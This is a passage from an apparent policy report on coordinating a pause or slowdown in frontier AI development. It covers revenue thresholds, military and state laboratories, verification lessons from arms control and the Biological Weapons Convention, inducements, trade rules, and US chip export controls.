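The most concrete proposal in Congress, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. A source told Bloomberg that Congress had added the proposal to its annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. If it passes in that form, companies could warn each other about a dangerous model but would gain no new right to agree on how fast to develop AI.

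Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption and favoured guidance. That seems right for shared tests and warnings about incidents, but guidance is a poor basis for an agreed limit on the speed of AI development, because the companies would still face private lawsuits.

### Who is too small to count

State laws use revenue to separate large developers from small ones. Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The Illinois law, SB 315, sets its threshold at $500 million in revenue. California uses the same threshold to define "large frontier developers", and counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

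Revenue is easy to measure and roughly indicates which companies can pay for an audit, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Suppose a company earns $480 million in 2027 and releases a model close to the frontier in March 2028. The company is below the revenue threshold, so Illinois does not require an audit. Customers then leave larger companies for the new model, and the company's revenue reaches $1.5 billion in 2028. If Illinois uses the previous year's revenue, as California does, the company becomes a large developer in January 2029, ten months after the release. If it published the model's weights, the audit will come too late to recall them.

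The company could probably pay for the training run. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rented for $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $8 million, less than 2 per cent of the company's revenue. The research and staff behind such a model cost far more.

A developer can also have plenty of money and no revenue. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. If it succeeded, it could cross the most dangerous threshold while still legally counting as a small company.

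New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The state later replaced this test with the $500 million revenue threshold. The spending test would have been more likely to cover a well-funded start-up, but it also would not have covered a training run as cheap as Kimi K2.5's.

### Reaching the frontier during a pause

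Ferguson said in August that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. Falling costs would help smaller companies more than usual during a pause, because the capabilities they were trying to match would stop advancing.

A rough calculation shows how much. Assume that the best models at the start of the pause took ten times as much computing as GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. At the same chip speed and price, the final training run would cost about $0.9 billion. In 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research computing as on its final runs, so the full bill would be about $9.2 billion. If better methods then halve the cost each year, a newcomer would need the following amounts, in billions of dollars:

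| Time since the pause began | Repeating all the research | Repeating half of it | Final run only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 year | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 years | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A start-up with $2 billion to spend on computing could afford to begin at once if it already knew what worked. If it had to repeat half the research, it would need to wait about 16 months for costs to fall, and if it had to repeat all of it, more than two years. In each case, it would then need several months to train and test the model. Departing staff matter so much because they can reduce the research a company has to repeat, which moves it from the left of the table towards the right. Costs could fall more slowly than the table assumes, since the leaders would be making fewer discoveries for others to use.

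These figures suggest that a one-year pause could safely leave out most small companies, but not a well-funded start-up whose staff came from the leading laboratories. A three-year pause would have to cover any developer able to raise about a billion dollars. In both cases, parties worried about losing control of a model should decide which developers to cover by looking at planned training runs and measured capabilities, because a revenue threshold would miss the start-up.

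A rule based on capability need not burden companies far from the frontier. A company that fine-tunes an older model for law firms would have no obligations, while one that planned to match the leaders would face the same limits as they do. The government could make this fairer by paying for tests when companies cannot afford them, and by choosing the testers itself so that no incumbent decides whether its rival passes.

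## Military programmes and state laboratories

The governments that would write and enforce a limit on AI companies also use AI for defence and intelligence, where being first matters most and secrecy is normal. An agreement among companies restrains only some of this work.

### Buying a model, building one and hiding one

An agreement among companies most affects a military that buys its models from them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the US military does so, with awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If all four companies stopped training stronger models, the Pentagon could not buy one from them, but it could still turn to a developer outside the agreement or press the companies for an exception.

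Safeguards are harder to maintain after a developer sells a model. An auditor can test the model before delivery, but without a security clearance, the auditor cannot see how an intelligence agency uses it on a classified network. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. If a government obtained a model's weights through such an arrangement, it could keep training the model after the developer stopped.

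An agreement between companies does not bind a state laboratory that trains its own models. The companies can affect the laboratory only as suppliers, by withholding chips, cloud computing or access to their models. Otherwise, only a law or a treaty can restrain it.

Evaluators inside the companies would have even less access to a secret programme, because they would learn of it only if a supplier or an employee told them.

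Some militaries adapt publicly released models instead of buying a model or training one from scratch. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described adapting Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's licence banned military use, but the weights were already public.

### What the law leaves out

Even binding AI law mostly exempts military use. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that people market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever does the work, including private contractors. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that a company sells to both an army and a hospital stays under the Act.

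The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has separate exemptions for national security and defence. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

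Governments insist on such clauses partly because they never gave these bodies power over defence. The EU's founding treaty, for example, leaves national security to each member state. Governments also do not want a regulator to delay a weapon that a rival is free to build, or to hold documents that a spy could steal.

Supporters of the EU exemption add that international law already governs military AI. That is a fair answer for a weapon that chooses targets, since the laws of war apply to attacks. But those laws do not limit how fast a defence ministry may train a model or require it to test whether the model would escape its control.

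In the American review of new AI models, companies offer their models to the state, and the National Security Agency has a leading role in testing them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. No published account of the review describes any duty for the government to submit its own models.

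### What state laboratories build

The largest known American state effort is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the mission brings together 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists.

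Genesis depends on companies for general-purpose AI. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes AI agents built on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway where scientists can pick a model and start work without waiting for a purchase order. The models the department trains itself are specialised for fields such as chemistry and materials.

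The Department of Energy's own language model is also largely a company's work. Genesis-Science-1 is to be an open-weight model for scientific computing. The national laboratories will supply data, tasks and tests, but the start-up Arcee AI will secure the computing power and train the model (Arcee AI, 2026). The department has also invited other organisations to contribute models and data (Department of Energy, 2026). A pacing agreement that Arcee had not signed would not directly slow this project.

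Genesis had set aside $293 million for research teams by July, FedScoop reported, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 projects by October. Divided among so many projects, the grants could not pay for a serious attempt to build a frontier model. But they do not include the government's supercomputers, which are large enough to matter.

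The American government has enough chips to train a model of GPT-5's size. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, has about 44,000. If each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the machine could complete the estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-5 in about six weeks. A run ten times larger would take 14 months. But El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and a laboratory would also need the data and methods that companies guard.

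Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that the weapons laboratories Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained together without pooling their data. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own files, then sent only the updated weights to the others. Software averaged the three sets of weights into one model, which was the starting point for the next round of training.

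Their reason was secrecy. The project's leader said commercial models often answer questions about nuclear weapons poorly because the relevant data are not available for training. An official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data. This goal differs from overtaking OpenAI, but a model far behind the frontier in general ability could still be dangerous in one field, and a limit on the largest training runs would not cover it.

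American intelligence agencies also rely on companies for some of their most sensitive work. A US official told the Associated Press that agencies had tested classified systems with Anthropic's Mythos model, which found weaknesses within hours (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official cautioned that Mythos could not necessarily have exploited the weaknesses that quickly.

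China's state-backed laboratories have come closer to the frontier. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has national and city government support, presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, then among the largest in the world. Since then companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have taken the lead. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1, a scientific model it released in 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen3, much as Genesis builds on American companies' models.

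There is therefore no good public evidence, as of December 2026, that any military or state laboratory is training a general frontier model by itself. A successful secret programme would leave no such evidence, so its absence is a better reason to doubt that Genesis is training one than to doubt that the Chinese army is. The absence still suggests that a pacing agreement among the leading companies would also slow most known state programmes, at least at first. But the longer the companies held back, the more reason a government would have to build the delayed models itself.

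The Chinese government may not distinguish American AI companies from the American state. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A Chinese general who shares this view would not be much reassured if Google promised restraint but the Pentagon did not.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

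That general would want to see inside American military sites before accepting a limit on Chinese ones. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states usually refuse because inspectors who can see everything also learn things that would help their own side win a war. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain the refusal, the paper argues, since a state could remove that fear by giving inspectors full access.

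In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The first state keeps its promise only if the monitor is likely enough to catch it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period. Success reveals itself, because the state then uses its new power to bargain.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
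- S is the value the agreement creates, which the other state can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating.
- G is what the cheater gains from the weapon, compared with being caught and punished.
- k is the cost of trying.

Suppose that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 2. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, monitoring must catch at least 22 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the minimum rises to 75 per cent. A government that thought one hidden training run could bring a decisive advantage would therefore demand very intrusive inspection.

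Openness also has a limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit the weaknesses it has found, than keep the agreement. If that limit is a detection rate of 50 per cent and compliance requires 75 per cent, no level of inspection satisfies both states. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two could always reach a deal in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

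Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods, including the interwar years and the 1990s. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They did not limit air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how small its stocks were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had stopped its weapons programmes, because the CIA had used earlier inspection teams to help people plotting against Saddam Hussein. American officials took this obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

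The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty needed inspections because satellites could lose track of mobile launchers. American negotiators first asked for access "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept the same access on their own soil. They settled for a narrower scheme, which included a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

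The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much arming a better inspection scheme would have prevented. Other scholars blame domestic politics for many failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy because safe inspections are weak.

### A data centre shared with the military

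AI resembles the aircraft factory more than the battleship, because civilian and military work use the same chips, often in the same building. In a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips, a company uses 80,000 and an intelligence agency rents 20,000. The agreement in this example bans any new training run as large as GPT-5's.

Inspectors with full access could check compliance with the ban, but they would also learn how much computing power the agency uses, what equipment it depends on and perhaps how to break in. If the agreement instead exempted the agency's wing, the 20,000 chips there could complete the banned training run in a little over three months.

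The parties could reduce the exemption to 1,000 chips. The agency would then need more than five years for the same run, so inspectors would mainly have to count the chips and check that no cable connected them to the rest. But 1,000 chips might be too few for an agency that wanted to run a large model for thousands of analysts.

They could also copy the missile sensor by putting a device on the cables between chips to measure the traffic without reading it. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups. But the device could miss training that needs less traffic, as in the weapons laboratories' prototype, where three sites trained one model by exchanging weights only between rounds. Reinforcement learning is also harder to distinguish from answering users' questions, because a model in training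 spends much of its time producing answers.

A neutral inspectorate might look at everything and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Both governments would have to believe that it was impartial and that no spy had joined it. Iraq had good reason to doubt this of its inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to chips. Tamper-resistant controls inside the chips might later replace some visits. The proposal lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

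If the agency moved into its own building, the commercial site would be easy to open to inspectors. But the parties would then have a military building that inspectors couldn't enter, which is the same problem the members of the Biological Weapons Convention had.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with weapons to deliver them. Research on vaccines and other defences remains legal, so the same fermenter can be lawful or unlawful depending on how its owner intends to use it.

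The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and served with Britain and the United States as one of its three official custodians. At about the same time, it expanded its biological weapons work. Biopreparat, founded in the early 1970s, ran research institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines, while the army kept its own closed laboratories. Together they employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991.

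The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Proof from inside the programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

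The convention had no inspectors and did not require members to declare their laboratories. A member that suspected another of a violation could consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that was hard to justify for vaccine work, but their hosts denied doing any weapons work.

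Later attempts to add inspections ran into the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Russia agreed to mutual visits in 1992 but never opened its main military biological sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have required declarations and visits, arguing that it would expose biodefence and business secrets and still fail to detect cheating.

Pasechnik defected in 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect, and confirmed a breach that outsiders had suspected for a decade. An AI agreement could not wait years for such evidence if a secret lead became decisive within months, so it would need protected ways for insiders to report a breach early.

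### Which computing sites can stay hidden

Large secret sites are more likely to be found under an AI agreement than under one covering fermenters, which are common equipment, because advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers and use a lot of electricity. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Chips | Electricity | Time for a GPT-5-size run | Time for a run ten times larger |
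|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 5 years | 52 years |
| 20,000 | 28 megawatts | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 19 days | 6 months |
| 700,000 | 980 megawatts | 3 days | 4 weeks |

A site in the last row uses as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Its substations and cooling equipment show up in satellite photographs long before it opens, so rivals can count such sites. A thousand chips would fit in an office building, and a 28-megawatt site looks like an ordinary commercial data centre. A government could also put a site of that size on a military base that already has its own power supply.

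Finding a facility also doesn't reveal what it is used for. El Capitan's location is public, but a photograph can't show whether the supercomputer is simulating a warhead or training a language model. The superintelligence treaty proposal would therefore combine chip sales records, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblower reports with short-notice inspections.

On these figures, a secret programme trying to surpass today's best models quickly would need a site too large to hide. A longer pause would change that. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, after three years 20,000 chips could do the work of the larger run in about four months.

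### Promises about human control

The two leading military powers have not publicly discussed limits on such programmes, but they have talked about how armed forces use AI. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, Mint reported. This understanding was separate from the civilian dialogue about AI incidents. In the same interview, Bessent said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

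These promises differ, because a computer that picks the target for one drone strike is making a military decision but perhaps not launching a major operation. The word "involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, which a slow human check would make harder.

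The understanding appeared in no written statement, so its terms rest on Bessent's account. An earlier promise covers much less but is better documented. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this, and the Chinese government's summary repeated it, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

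Neither promise included a way to verify compliance. Inspectors would have to trace orders through the other side's command system, which both militaries would be extremely reluctant to show a rival. The promises also do not limit what a government may build. An army could keep a human in charge of every weapon it owns and still train the world's most capable model at an uninspected site.

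## Inducements, trade restrictions and supply controls

The parties to an agreement can pay an outsider to join, make staying out expensive, withhold what it needs to build advanced AI, or threaten to stop it by force. Governments have tried each of these to control ozone-destroying chemicals or nuclear weapons, and the results depended heavily on the country involved.

### Paying outsiders to join

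An inducement has to cover what a developer would lose by joining. In the ten-developer example, that loss is 2.5 for every developer after the fourth, so a payment slightly above 2.5 would persuade each of them to join. The other developers could afford it, because each new member adds 9 to their combined benefit. But once they start paying, a developer that would have joined without payment has a reason to wait for an offer.

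The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, kept this problem small. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed on a fund to cover those countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund paid only these extra costs, so countries had little to gain by holding out for more. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

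In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to use inducements for AI through its AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to give countries and companies access to the most advanced American models and the chips needed to train them if they accepted certain safety and security measures. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody knows how many would have accepted the measures.

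A country could take the chips and then leave the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty drafted by MIRI researchers in November 2025, addresses this risk by restricting chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, since chips become outdated within a few years. Sales of chip-making equipment would need approval from both the United States and China, because a country might build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

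Inducements can also target individuals. A pause would leave some AI researchers without work, and an outsider might hire them. The MIRI researchers point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

### What a laggard can offer a leader

Sometimes the country leading in AI is the one that needs persuading. In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine when such a country would enter a treaty. They propose a tamper-resistant processor, attached to an AI chip, that could prove what the chip had been doing or block forbidden uses.

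In their model, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each of two countries. A country that races instead can expect

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W)

- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which leaves both countries with 0.
- P(W) is the country's chance of winning. The loser also gets 0.

A country prefers the agreement if racing is worth less than 1. In the paper's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10 per cent, so a country joins only if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance would expect 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse. If P(doom) were 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.96 and the same leader would join.

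Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive. They don't calculate how large these would have to be, but their example gives the following amounts:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader expects from racing | Laggard expects from racing | Concession needed | Laggard keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 | none | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
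| 95% | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Even a laggard that is far behind does better by paying the leader to accept an agreement than by racing. The agreement is worth 2 to the two countries together and the race 1.35, so a payment can leave both better off. But if U(W), the value of winning, rose above about 2.2 at the same risk, a leader certain to win would want more than the laggard could give.

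When the danger is great enough, racing is not worthwhile, however large the lead. The paper gives this threshold as a P(doom) of 1/U(W), but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). If U(W) is 1.5, the threshold is 33 per cent rather than 67. In this example, the leader would therefore join without a concession at a much lower risk than the paper implies.

An American government would probably value a lasting lead more than any other concession, but Chinese critics of pacing object to such a lead. China could offer something else, such as guaranteed exports of rare earths or earlier inspections of its own data centres. The American government would value such an offer only as far as it trusted China to honour it.

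The model also assumes that losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing safely were worth 0.3, the leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would need a concession of 0.13 instead of 0.08. The laggard would still gain by offering it.

Smaller countries may need a different inducement. Aarne and Petrie warn that these countries may have little reason to cooperate if only the major powers can approve changes to the rules. They suggest giving smaller countries a collective vote, so that those countries have some power over an agreement that restricts them.

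### Reassuring those who fear the leader

An outsider may also worry about what the leader will do with its lead. Patell and Guest consider a future in which the United States might gain AI powerful enough to overcome every rival's defences, including nuclear deterrence. They doubt this is possible, but a government that thought it was possible might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The same fear could keep a country out of a restraint agreement, since the leader might end the pause while it was still ahead.

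They therefore recommend considering a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. One method is to make breaking the promise damaging. For example, a president could commit publicly, so that abandoning the commitment would mean losing credibility at home and abroad.

Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses in such promises. First, a penalty that looks large today, such as $100 billion, might not deter a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, a sincere president may change their mind or leave office. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

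A stronger method would make the threatening action difficult or impossible. Ideas in the paper include hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities. The most effective versions may depend on technology that nobody has built yet.

Many Americans would see all this as an undeserved concession. Patell and Guest reply that it would benefit the United States by making a very costly war less likely. They note that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

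The reassurance does not have to be complete, because rivals will be unsure whether AI can give anyone such power and whether America would abuse it. Partial reassurance might keep them from attacking until the balance of power changed. Persuading a rival to stop developing AI would take more reassurance, since its government would be giving up its best protection against a broken promise.

### The ozone treaty's trade rules

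The Montreal Protocol combined its payments with a penalty for countries outside. Under Article 4, members had to take several steps against non-members:

- They had to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993.
- They had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans, and ban imports of these products as well.
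- They had to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Electronics manufacturers, for instance, used one of the chemicals to clean circuit boards. The members decided in 1993 that such a ban was impracticable.
- They had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and stop offering new subsidies for such exports.

Without these rules, a country outside the treaty could have made refrigerators for markets that members had to leave. Instead, countries that stayed out lost more customers each time another country joined. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, though the fund and the invention of affordable substitutes also contributed.

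The ten-developer example shows why such a rule matters more as an agreement grows. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each lost trading partner lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. With four members, a fifth developer would get 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With six members, a seventh would get 3 by staying out and 3.5 by joining, so it joins, and the last three then join too. If a developer then left, its payoff would fall from 6.5 to 4.5.

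If the members lose 0.5 for each lost partner as well, outsiders start joining only after eight developers have signed. The members must also be willing to impose the ban. In the ozone case they had good reason to, because cutting off trade kept production from moving to countries outside the agreement.

### A trade rule for AI services

For AI, the closest equivalent of the chemicals is the use of advanced chips, whether a developer buys or rents them, and the equivalent of a refrigerator is an online service that runs on an outsider's model. The parties could stop their companies from buying such services, hosting the model or handling payments for it. They could not do much about software or films that people made with the model's help, since a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote a program.

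The American chip rule of November 2026 contains a similar provision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the government could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. This threat protects American export controls rather than safety limits, but it links a country's ordinary trade to its conduct on AI.

A ban on services would reduce the income of a company that sells access to its models abroad. That may be enough to restrain a company that needs the money for its next training run, but one with a large home market could carry on. The ban would hardly affect a state laboratory with no customers, and it would not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

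Article 4 also had an exception that let members trade with a non-member if it had supplied data showing that it complied with the treaty's limits and the members agreed that it did. A similar exception in an AI agreement could let a Chinese developer that accepted the parties' audits sell its services in their countries, even if Beijing had signed nothing. This would reward restraint by an individual company, though Beijing could forbid the company to admit foreign auditors.

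### What nuclear suppliers achieved

A country that does not care about trade may still depend on others for equipment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports.

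Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has required most buyers to place all their nuclear activities under international inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel could not accept this without exposing or giving up their weapons programmes. France belonged to the group from the start but did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, which shows that a supplier can help enforce an agreement it has not signed.

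The controls made nuclear weapons slower and more expensive to build, but they did not stop a determined government. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought parts from European companies and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection condition at the United States' request. India could then buy civilian reactors and fuel without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its weapons. An important country may conclude from this that suppliers will make a deal with it if it stays outside long enough.

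### Controls on AI chips

Advanced AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because fewer companies can make them. According to the MIRI researchers, Nvidia designs the vast majority, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors for them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that TSMC needs. An agreement would therefore need Taiwan's help. Taiwan is outside the nuclear treaty too, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a separate arrangement. The researchers would copy this arrangement for AI.

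The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in January 2026 it relaxed its policy on certain chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a policy of normally refusing applications to export them to China with one of considering each case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller could ship China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer also had to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.

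In November the government tightened the rules. A Chinese developer had been able to rent American chips in a data centre outside China, which the old controls did not prevent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.
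- They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.
- Chip factories face stricter rules when they make advanced processors for designers whom the government has not approved.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that most sales to the United Arab Emirates need a licence too. The new rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exports of model weights.

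The Vanguard USA puts the threshold for "significant" computing at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 750 chips would need seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5 and seven years for one like GPT-5. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing from several unconnected data centres, which would suit experiments and services for customers better than a large training run.

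The rule may be less strict in practice than it is as written. Officials will consider applications from data centres case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers also have 90 days to obtain a licence, so as of early December 2026 the rule has had little time to have an effect.

### Leaks and Chinese substitutes

Enforcement can be weak, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Investigators suspected the Singapore company of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the agency in charge. The department restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other companies in the region on 23 November, after the affair became a public scandal.

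There is no reliable public count of the chips that have leaked. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He made the promise on 29 November, more than four years after the first restrictions.

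China may also replace American chips with its own. Rhodium Group estimates how many times as much computing power the United States will have as Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Its two scenarios are a loose policy, in which Chinese companies may rent from the big American cloud providers, and strict enforcement against smuggling, remote access and licensed sales:

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking struggles | Gap in 2030 if it expands quickly |
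|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Critics of strict controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that the controls push China to become self-reliant sooner. The Chinese analysts Tao quotes also expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips, though they accept that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing.

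If the critics are entirely right, Chinese chipmaking would expand quickly under a strict policy and struggle under a loose one. By Rhodium's figures, the gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, though the strict policy would have produced a larger gap in 2027. But after 2030, under the strict policy, the United States would face a Chinese industry that no longer needed its chips, and would have lost its main way of slowing China down.

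Widening the gap in computing power widens the gap in capability by a smaller proportion. Raising the computing gap from 7 to 12 times would add at most two and a half months of lead, at the Institute for Progress's rate of about three months per doubling. Chip controls also do not stop methods from reaching Chinese laboratories through published research, rumour or theft.

Rhodium Group expects American policy to remain muddled, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation. Anthropic and others argue that the United States can safely slow down only if it slows China too, so uncertain or weak controls give opponents of a domestic slowdown a reason to refuse. But strict controls give Beijing a reason to reject any invitation to join an agreement. To address both problems, the United States could keep the controls and offer to lift them for countries that accept verified limits.

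### The MIRI draft treaty

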